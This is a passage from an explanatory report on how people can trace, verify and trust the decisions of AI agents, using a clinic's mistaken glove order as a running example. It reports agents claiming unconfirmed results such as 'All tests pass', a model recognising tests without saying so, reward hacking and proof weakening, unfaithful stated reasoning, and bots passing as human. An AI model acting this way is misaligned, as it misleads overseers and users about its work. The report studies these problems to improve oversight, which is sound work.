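Both workspaces gave access to the full log, including the options the agent had set aside, but participants often could not find those options in the standard workspace. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 in the standard workspace. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas, down from 12.0 on a 20-point scale, and 13 of the 14 participants reported a decrease. Eight treated the abandoned options as ideas they might return to. But three found it easier to keep their place in the standard workspace.

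These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Suh and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught more errors, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers were nearly as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed one. Some of Suh and colleagues' participants also found the two workspaces equally useful for judging whether the findings answered their question. Their study is better evidence that a complete log can hide what a reader needs, because both conditions contained the same information and differed only in its arrangement.

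Six participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Two others found the agent's decisions but not the reasons they were looking for.

All 12 interviewees said they delegated more work when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One took the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent set out the options with its reasons. The interviews do not show whether those recommendations deserved to be followed that often.

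### When the agent loses context

A trace can mislead an investigator by including text the agent no longer had. A language model works from a limited amount of text at each step, so on long tasks the surrounding software may condense earlier material into notes. If the notes read "gloves, medium, by Friday", the agent no longer has the detail about latex, even though the full instruction is still at the top of the trace. The investigator needs the exact text the model received at the step in question.

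An agent's memory can carry a mistake from one run to the next. Suppose the clinic's agent wrongly saves L-20 as the usual glove and reorders it a month later. The second trace appears to show the agent correctly ordering the usual product, because the mistake is in a different file. As Wang and colleagues point out, a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. To trace the mistake, the investigator needs a record of when the agent saved the memory and on what basis.

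### A minimal explanation record

A shorter record might be easier to use. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey led by researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto, propose a standard one that they call the Minimal Explanation Packet. An agent would produce a packet for each outcome, containing:

- a short summary of the plan, with the main decision points and the alternatives the agent rejected
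- references to the evidence, including digests of the sources
- the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool
- any safety rules the agent triggered and any disparities between groups of people
- digital signatures and timestamps
- estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps, where available

Software would check each packet before releasing the decision. It would reject a packet that lacked a signature, did not match the underlying trace, showed too large a disparity between groups, or showed the agent departing too far from its plan. If it rejected a packet, it would alert a person and undo the decision.

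The clinic's agent planned to buy N-21 but received a confirmation for L-20, so a strict comparison could have caught the mistake. Software that scored agreement by the share of matching steps might have missed it, because one mismatch in seven would give 86%, enough to pass a threshold of 80%. The confirmation also arrived only after the agent had placed the order, so canceling it would have required the supplier's agreement.

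Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet with users or in a working system. Their sample packet has no field for the model version, which an investigator would want if the agent's behaviour had changed after an update. An investigator would also still need the full trace to find a choice that the summary left out, so the packet is best used as an index to the trace.

### What full records cost

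Detailed records expose people who never agreed to appear in them. The ethical black box has optional fields for sound from a robot's microphones and images from its cameras. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *IEEE P7001* that autonomous systems may well capture data about bystanders. An office agent's trace can contain private emails and customers' addresses. If the receptionist had told the agent why the gloves mattered, the clinic's log would hold a nurse's medical details.

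A full trace is also valuable to a thief, since it may contain passwords, account numbers and a description of how the organisation works. Raza and colleagues recommend selective disclosure, especially for an agent's memory and its exchanges with tools. For example, the clinic's manager could see the order, while only an authorised investigator could open the rest. Storing a digest instead of a document also helps, because someone can later use it to confirm that a document is the one the agent used. But if the original is gone, its contents can't be recovered from the digest.

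Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record, and Wang and colleagues found few reports of traces that would reveal tampering. Each entry can include a digest of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. But this makes it harder to delete personal information, which data protection law may require. The clinic could keep the nurse's details in a separate file and put only a digest of them in the chain. It could then delete the file without breaking any links, but a later investigator could no longer see why the gloves had to be latex-free.

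## Verifiability: checking claims about an agent

A log that nobody has altered can still contain a false statement. When the clinic's agent mistakenly wrote "I have ordered 40 boxes of latex-free gloves", even the most secure log would have preserved the error. Someone still had to check the claim against the supplier's confirmation.

People can check an agent's output, its decision rules or its internal computation. At the clinic, checking the output means looking up the product code on the confirmation. Checking the rules means finding out whether the agent could ever place an order over $500 without a manager's approval. Checking the internal computation means examining the numbers inside the language model for signs of what it was responding to when it allowed substitutes. Most users check only the output and leave the rest to developers and auditors.

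### Explanations that help people check an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. The paper set out to explain a series of experiments in which people who saw an AI's reasons mostly did not accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, although researchers had expected them to. Some explanations led people to accept more bad advice.

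Fok and Weld count an explanation as successful when it leads to complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In 24 of the 29 results they collected, the explanation described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that weighed most, but gave people no way to verify that answer. Twenty-one of those 24 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people may have done just as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanations did allow verification, and all five showed complementary performance. The split may be exaggerated, since Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

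Two of their examples show the difference. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference work that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. Asked whether a film review is positive, an AI answers "yes" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what drove the AI's answer, but a reader who looks only at them will still accept the wrong answer.

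Computer scientists have long studied problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished one by looking once at each link. The finished colouring is called a certificate, and Fok and Weld think a useful explanation similarly lets people check an answer without solving the problem themselves.

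A certificate proves only one claim. A legal path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but if the path crosses a wall, the exit may still be reachable another way. If an AI says that one of three exits is the nearest, showing the route to that exit doesn't help much. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each of the three. Agents often make comparative claims like this. A link to the supplier's page would confirm that N-21 gloves cost $12 a box, but the receptionist would need the prices and delivery dates of the other latex-free gloves to confirm that N-21 gloves are the cheapest available by Friday.

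Fok and Weld consider it less important for a single decision that an explanation be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. A student might guess the solution to an equation and then substitute it to show that it works. The teacher can check this even though it isn't how the student found the solution. Faithful explanations matter more to someone debugging a system or learning over time what it can do.

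Being able to check an AI's answer also doesn't give a person the right answer when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, and a person can always tell whether it is right. Someone who solves 80% of the problems alone will solve 82% with the AI's help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who solves 50% alone will solve 55%.

### The maze experiments

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people check more when checking takes less effort. In five studies, 731 people recruited online tried to find which of four possible exits was the true way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion,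 while others also saw the AI's route, which crossed a wall when the AI was wrong.

| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion alone, or with a highlighted route | Less over-reliance with the route in 50×50 mazes; no clear difference in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
| 2 | 170 | Route highlighted, or written out as directions | More over-reliance with written directions |
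| 3 | 31 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Least over-reliance when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | Explanations worth more in harder mazes, and when highlighted |

The first study helps to explain why earlier experiments had found so little. Following the AI's route through a small maze takes people about as much work as finding the exit themselves, but in a large maze the route saves them a great deal of work. The estimate for medium mazes was in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

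The written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. Those who got them over-relied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation. Suh and colleagues compared two ways to display the same log, and their results also suggest that how information is arranged matters.

When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw that version, and each was shown only a few wrong suggestions. The colour change also depended on software that could detect an illegal move, and such software could have rejected the wrong suggestions without involving a person.

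Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The effect of the bonus supports this. Their mazes were an easy case, though, with low stakes, rules everyone understood and explanations that always exposed the AI's mistakes. They also mention a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

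A language model's explanations are easier to read than a maze route but often harder to check. In two of Fok and Weld's five successful results, people did well by questioning a language model interactively. Later tests were less encouraging. Chenglei Si and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), asked 80 people to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they over-relied on the model when its explanation was wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both findings fit Fok and Weld's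 argument, since a source lets the reader check the answer against something outside the model.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a particular piece of work depends on four quantities: the chance that it contains an error (p), the chance that the check catches the error (d), the loss that catching it would prevent (L) and the cost of the check (c). The check is worth making when

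p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of the clinic agent's orders are wrong, and each wrong order costs $200 if nobody catches it. The manager's time is worth $40 an hour. Reading the full trace takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Reading a good summary takes two minutes and catches 50%.

| | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading | $10.00 | $1.33 |
| Expected saving if an error costs $200 | $8.00 | $5.00 |
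| Net benefit | −$2.00 | $3.67 |
| Expected saving if an error costs $1,000 | $40.00 | $25.00 |
| Net benefit | $30.00 | $23.67 |

If an error costs $200, the manager should read the summary, even though it misses more than the full trace does. Reading the trace would cost more than it saves. If an error costs $1,000, the full trace is the better choice. The two are equally good at about $578. Reading the trace starts to save more than it costs at $250, so between $250 and $578 it is worth reading only if there is no summary.

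The formula should count only losses that the check can still prevent. If the supplier doesn't accept returns, the manager gains little by finding the mistake after the order has gone through. Checking an hour earlier might have saved the full $200. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the manager wrongly cancels 5% of good orders, and each cancellation wastes $20, that adds an average of about 95 cents to the cost of each check.

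People rarely know how good their own checks are. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested caught about 39% of silent faults, but their confidence did not reflect this. Someone who believes that a quick look catches 80% of errors when it catches 39% will trust it too much. The chance of error is also hard to estimate for a new kind of task.

The person who has to check an agent's claim may not be the one harmed if it is wrong. A receptionist with a queue at the desk loses two minutes by reading the summary, but the latex gloves put the nurse with the allergy at risk. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed people's behaviour with 49 cents, and an employer could do the same by allowing time for checks.

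By this rule, skipping a check can be the right decision even when the work turns out to be wrong. For a $30 error, reading the summary is worth 75 cents but costs $1.33. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure. An experiment that counts accepted errors will record over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, even though the strategy was sound.

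### Proving what an agent will decide

A manager who checks an order learns only about that order. To learn about future orders, someone has to check the agent's decision rules. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, which can show that a program has a stated property in every case the proof covers, including untested cases.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster proposed using formal verification to check an agent's decisions. They had in mind systems such as unmanned aircraft, in which one program makes the high-level decisions and separate software moves the controls. The deciding program, which they call a rational agent, has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so a tool called a model checker can explore the choices the agent could make and look for one that breaks a rule.

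The clinic's rule could be that the agent does not place an order if it believes that the order exceeds $500 and that no manager has approved it. If the agent's decision depends on 20 yes-or-no beliefs, there are 1,048,576 combinations, too many for a person to check but few enough for a computer. If the model checker finds a combination in which the agent breaks the rule, it returns that case as a counterexample, which the developer can examine to fix the agent.

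The proof concerns what the agent believes, which may be false. Fisher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody can model the whole physical world accurately. They aim to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be wrong. The clinic's software left delivery out of the glove order's total, so an agent using that figure would have broken the clinic's rule even though the proof held.

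A language-model agent is harder to verify because it has no explicit list of beliefs and plans for a model checker to work through. Its choices depend on billions of numbers and on the text it receives. Developers can still verify the ordinary software around the model. For example, if every order has to pass through a small program that enforces a spending limit, developers can prove that the limit holds whatever the model writes, provided the model has no other way to place an order. This works well for limits on spending or file access, but poorly for a rule such as "don't reveal anything embarrassing about a colleague", because nobody knows how to state that rule precisely enough for a proof.

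### What machine-checked proofs leave open

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. One of its best-known successes is seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code, which took 20 person-years to verify. Language models have greatly reduced the work that proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

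People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. A proof is another kind of certificate, hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because a small, separately verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

The proofs cover 239 entry points that developers already used for fuzz testing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program always exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the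 code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

If an agent uses one of these libraries to open an email attachment, the proofs give some reason to think that a malicious file will not crash the library and take control of the computer. However, many agents run on x86 processors, and the RISC-V proofs do not cover the same source code compiled for x86, which is a different program. Verification of x86 programs is starting too. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof that covers an x86 Linux program from start to finish. Verifying the compiled program also removes the need to assume that the compiler has no bugs.

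None of these proofs concerns an agent's choices. An agent built entirely from crash-proof libraries could still order latex gloves. Even in ordinary software, many faults cause no crash. A purchasing program that leaves out delivery charges, for example, still exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

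Before anyone can prove that software does what people want, somebody has to write down what they want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that language models often get this step wrong. Their employer sells verification services and so benefits from the warning, but they support it with other people's research. One team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Across leading language models, such formal descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system.

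A valid proof can also fail to support the claim it was meant to check. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step of arithmetic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The translator's formal version of the step required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Similarly, it is easy to prove that an agent never emails a patient without consent if the formal model leaves out the agent's ability to send email.

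Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. An auditor who receives a machine-checked proof can therefore leave the steps to the proof checker and focus on what the proof shows, for which version of the software, and under which assumptions.

### Looking inside the model

When nobody can write a rule precisely enough to prove that an agent follows it, researchers can examine the model itself. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent.

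Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

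The need for verification is growing because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on an agent's trace may therefore see less of what led to its choices.

The natural language autoencoder, a new tool, turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information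 about the activation.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for every other check because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

A description can contain false statements even when the match is close. The first copy could add a false detail without worsening the match if the second copy ignored it, and the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt and observing how the model responded.

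A probe is a simpler tool that looks for a single pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as cheating on a test. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so independent tests would be useful. Other methods are at an earlier stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary improvements to a technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

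These tools can support a specific claim, such as that a model recognised it was being tested. They cannot yet show that a model has no hidden aim, since a probe trained on known forms of cheating may miss a new one. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

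Outsiders also need access to the model. They can examine the activations of a model they can download, but for a closed model they usually have to trust the developer's account of what it found. The clinic could not run any of these checks on a rented agent built on a closed model.

An imperfect monitor can still help people decide which traces to read. Suppose the developer's monitor flags 60% of the clinic's wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it flags about 78, of which 30 are wrong. About 39% of flagged orders are therefore wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. If the full trace still reveals 80% of errors and each error costs $200, reading the trace of a flagged order is worth about $62, well above the $10 it costs. Reading the trace of an unflagged order is worth only about $3.50, so the manager should read just the summary.

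## Non-deception: agents that do not misstate what they are or did

A manager who reads only the summary depends on the agent to describe its work accurately. An agent can give a false impression without meaning to. The clinic's agent may have missed the change of product code, but its message about latex-free gloves would still have misled the receptionist.

### How appearance suggests ability

The IEEE Global Initiative uses "honest design" to mean design that lets users "see through" a machine's appearance and work out what it can do. This is harder for a machine that seems human than for a radio, because people quickly infer mental and social abilities from human-like signals. A caller who hears a sympathetic voice on a helpline expects the speaker to remember the start of the call and notice when the caller is upset. In people, those abilities usually come with such a voice, but a designer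 can give a machine the voice without them. The IEEE Global Initiative therefore holds designers responsible when a product's appearance implies abilities that the product lacks.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) discusses Google Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and imitated human speech, including the "ums" and "ahs". People often make these sounds when they are unsure. Duplex used them to sound human, so a listener who took them as a sign of doubt would have been mistaken.

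Agents that work in text give human-like signals too. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought and often improves the result. Users may see these steps in full, a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "planning". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such displays make a system look like a person thinking a problem through, which encourages people to defer to it.

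On this account, people defer to a system that seems human only if they also believe it knows better than they do. Everyone accepts that strangers can think, but few would ask one to calculate a drug dose. Computers already have a reputation for being precise and objective, so a system that also seems to reason like a person benefits from both impressions. Users may then overestimate the range of its abilities. If a program detects pneumonia well on chest scans, a doctor might assume that it can also diagnose rarer lung diseases. That would often be a fair guess about a human specialist, whose skills come from the same training, but the program may have learned only the one task.

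Lack and colleagues argue for this effect but do not test it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) provides evidence from an experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers. Participants saw scores for each candidate's education and experience, decided whether to hire, and then decided again after seeing an AI's recommendation. Some groups also saw the AI's reasoning, either brief or extensive. After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third score, for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this score.

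| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, two scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, three scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the third score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group relied less on the AI once they knew something it didn't, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and the extra knowledge improved their accuracy less. The smaller improvement may be partly because seeing the reasoning had already raised their accuracy slightly in the first 20 rounds, leaving less room to improve. Extensive reasoning had about the same effect as brief reasoning, which suggests that people responded more to whether reasons were given than to how many there were.

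The participants knew something the AI did not, much as the teacher knew where the pupils lived when the agent did not. They also had an advantage over the teacher, because the researchers had told them exactly what the AI was missing.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons at all. The hiring experiment only partly supports this, because when people and the AI had the same two scores, the AI judged better and people were right to follow it more often.

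### What disclosure costs

The most basic fact about an agent is that it is a machine, and telling people so can change how they treat it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate in each round. Each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

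The researchers recruited 698 people online, each of whom played at least 50 rounds. About half played against another person and half against a bot, a learning program that rewarded cooperation and punished repeated defection. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the others, which let them separate the effect of what participants were told from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

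People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with humans. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, even if it was a person. The penalty was about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. It appeared in the second and third rounds, when people responded less generously to a supposed bot than to a supposed human with the same record. It was not clearly present in the first round, when people knew only the partner's label. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human made almost no difference.

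Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, repeated the game with GPT-5.2, a language model that could talk, unlike those bots. Their 234 participants earned 30 points per round if both players cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated would average 150 points each. A player who always defected, against a partner who stopped cooperating after the first round, would average about 105 (37 + 4 × 17).

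Participants who could not chat with the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a conversation before each game and 85% with one before every round. People who could chat with another human before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who could chat with the AI, though this gap had largely closed by the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos therefore found no penalty for being a machine once the two sides could talk. No human pairs played without chatting, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty would have appeared without conversation. Rewards and punishments may also help. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which they reduced the bias against partners that people took for machines.

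People were also less guarded with the AI. Their most common strategy was to cooperate whatever happened, which fitted 40% of participants, compared with 15% of those who faced a human. Participants with a human partner most often copied the other player's last move. Cooperating unconditionally did people little harm because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but an agent designed to take advantage of them could do well.

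### Trust in people who use AI

Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person who delegates the work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in all of them people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that their professor graded with AI, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when graphic designers disclosed it (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell less among participants with a favourable view of technology.

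In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann think that disclosing AI use makes work seem less legitimate, because people expect human effort and judgement. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six thought this was inappropriate in some way, describing it as unusual, insincere and a way of avoiding work. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the questions had already defined appropriateness in terms of common practice, doing one's job properly and sincerity. In a follow-up experiment, 94 people read a dismissal notice from a managing director, and those who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less.

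The amount of detail in a disclosure may affect trust more than these results suggest. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had one line about AI, and others had a paragraph that described what the AI did, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only when articles included the paragraph, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it.

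The one-line disclosure may have reduced trust less because it conveyed so little. Readers of lightly edited articles saw a note that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which leaves unclear what the tool did. The study was also small. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the experiments on disclosure sampled only people in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and that the effect in advertising was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

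### Why the cost does not justify concealment

The fall in trust in these results is a loss only if the earlier trust was deserved, though it could tempt a company to let its agents pass as human, or an employee to hide the use of one. People who don't know about the AI are judging the work under a false belief. Suppose clients expect a designer's work to be good 90% of the time, but the designer now relies on an AI whose work is good 80% of the time. If disclosure lowers the clients' expectation to 75%, their trust becomes more accurate, because it goes from 10 points too high to 5 points too low. If the AI's work were good 90% of the time, the same drop would make their trust less accurate. An experiment that measures only how much people trust someone cannot distinguish between these cases.

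Behaviour is a better indicator. Prajod and colleagues gave readers tokens they could spend to see an article's source. Readers checked sources least when there was no disclosure, more when there was a one-line disclosure, and most when the disclosure was a paragraph long. Careful readers may be right to check an AI-written article more, but interest in the subject also led people to check.

Concealing AI use is also risky for the person who does it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. They suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that openness may therefore be the better policy. Whether it is better depends on the chance of being caught. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 32, concealment loses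 less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below half. Self-interest will therefore not lead everyone to disclose, which is one reason some laws require it.

The main objection to concealment is that it takes a choice away from the person deceived. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that people would have to consent to machines that pass as human, but they note that a bot cannot ask permission to pose as a person without revealing that it is a bot. They suggest that people might instead agree to a general policy, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen so the jury could not see who was playing.

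The comparison with a blind audition is of limited help, because the jury knows that the screen is hiding something and does not form a false belief about the player. A caller who mistakes a bot for a person has a false belief, and may act on it by confiding in the bot or trusting what it says. Nature Middle East (2019) quotes a response to the experiment from Mittelstadt, who favours a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

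A company can also get people to cooperate with its agents without deceiving them. In Anwar and Georgalos's study, participants knew they were playing against an AI, and a short conversation with it was enough to get them to cooperate.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An agent can say that it is a machine and still give a false account of its decisions. When the clinic's agent explains why it chose N-21 gloves, the language model that made the choice also generates the explanation, producing text that fits the question and the preceding conversation. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the choice. The agent might cite the delivery date when it had picked the first product on the page. Both reasons lead to the same order, so the order does not show which one the agent used.

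Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its stated reasoning is incomplete. For example, if the hint changes 30 answers and the model mentions it in 12 of those cases, its disclosure rate is 40%. The test covers only influences that researchers thought to plant, so a model could mention every hint and still leave out a bias that nobody has looked for.

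Lack and colleagues cite several studies, including one from Anthropic in 2025, that found that a model's chain of thought does not always represent how it reached its answer. Even a faithful account can lead a reader to accept a wrong answer, as in the film review example.

False explanations can persuade people even when there are signs of error. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians saw AI recommendations with explanations. Many failed to notice when two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some clinicians excused the contradiction by saying that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also cite research in which even explanations with random content increased trust.

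Some people are easier to mislead than others. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people were more likely to follow incorrect AI advice after reading explanations, while experienced doctors were more resistant. Doctors can compare an explanation with what they know about the disease, but people who delegate a task because they lack the knowledge to do it themselves are less able to do this.

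### What agents leave out of their reports

Agents also describe what they did, and researchers can compare these descriptions with a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents took 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The surrounding software, rather than the agents, logged each action as it happened.

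An agent's final report referred to an average of 9.4% of its actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The low percentage is not alarming by itself, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. To test how much a reader could infer from the report, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked which types of action it implied. The answers scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented actions.

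Nearly all reports were incomplete, and almost equally so whether or not the work turned out well. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions. A developer therefore cannot treat an incomplete report as a sign of trouble.

An omission misleads people when the missing information would have changed their decision. A receptionist who uses an agent to order gloves does not need to know how many catalogue pages the agent opened, but does need to know that the supplier sent a different glove.

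Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project, but the log showed it only inspecting existing records. A third reported sending its changes to a shared server, though its last command had only checked their status. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich regard such claims as results presented as confirmed when no step in the log could have confirmed them, rather than as pure inventions.

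About a third of all claims concerned outcomes like these, and they are the claims a reader most needs to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could flag any outcome claim that has no verifying action in the log. It would flag "All tests pass" unless the agent had run the tests. The same rule would help at the clinic, where the software would flag "latex-free gloves ordered" unless the agent had compared the product code on the confirmation with the one it ordered.

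In the study, a language model judged claims that simple text matching could not settle, and the researchers then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support in the log for 66 of the claims, while the human check found support for only 36. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check rejected, which is a reason for caution when using one model to check another's reports. The study does not establish how often agents make false claims, and these results do not show that most of their claims are false, because the sample consisted of the harder ones.

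### Reports that follow the plan

The clinic's agent planned to order latex-free gloves, received confirmation of something else, and reported the plan as though it had worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this pattern with a measure they call the repair index:

Repair index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

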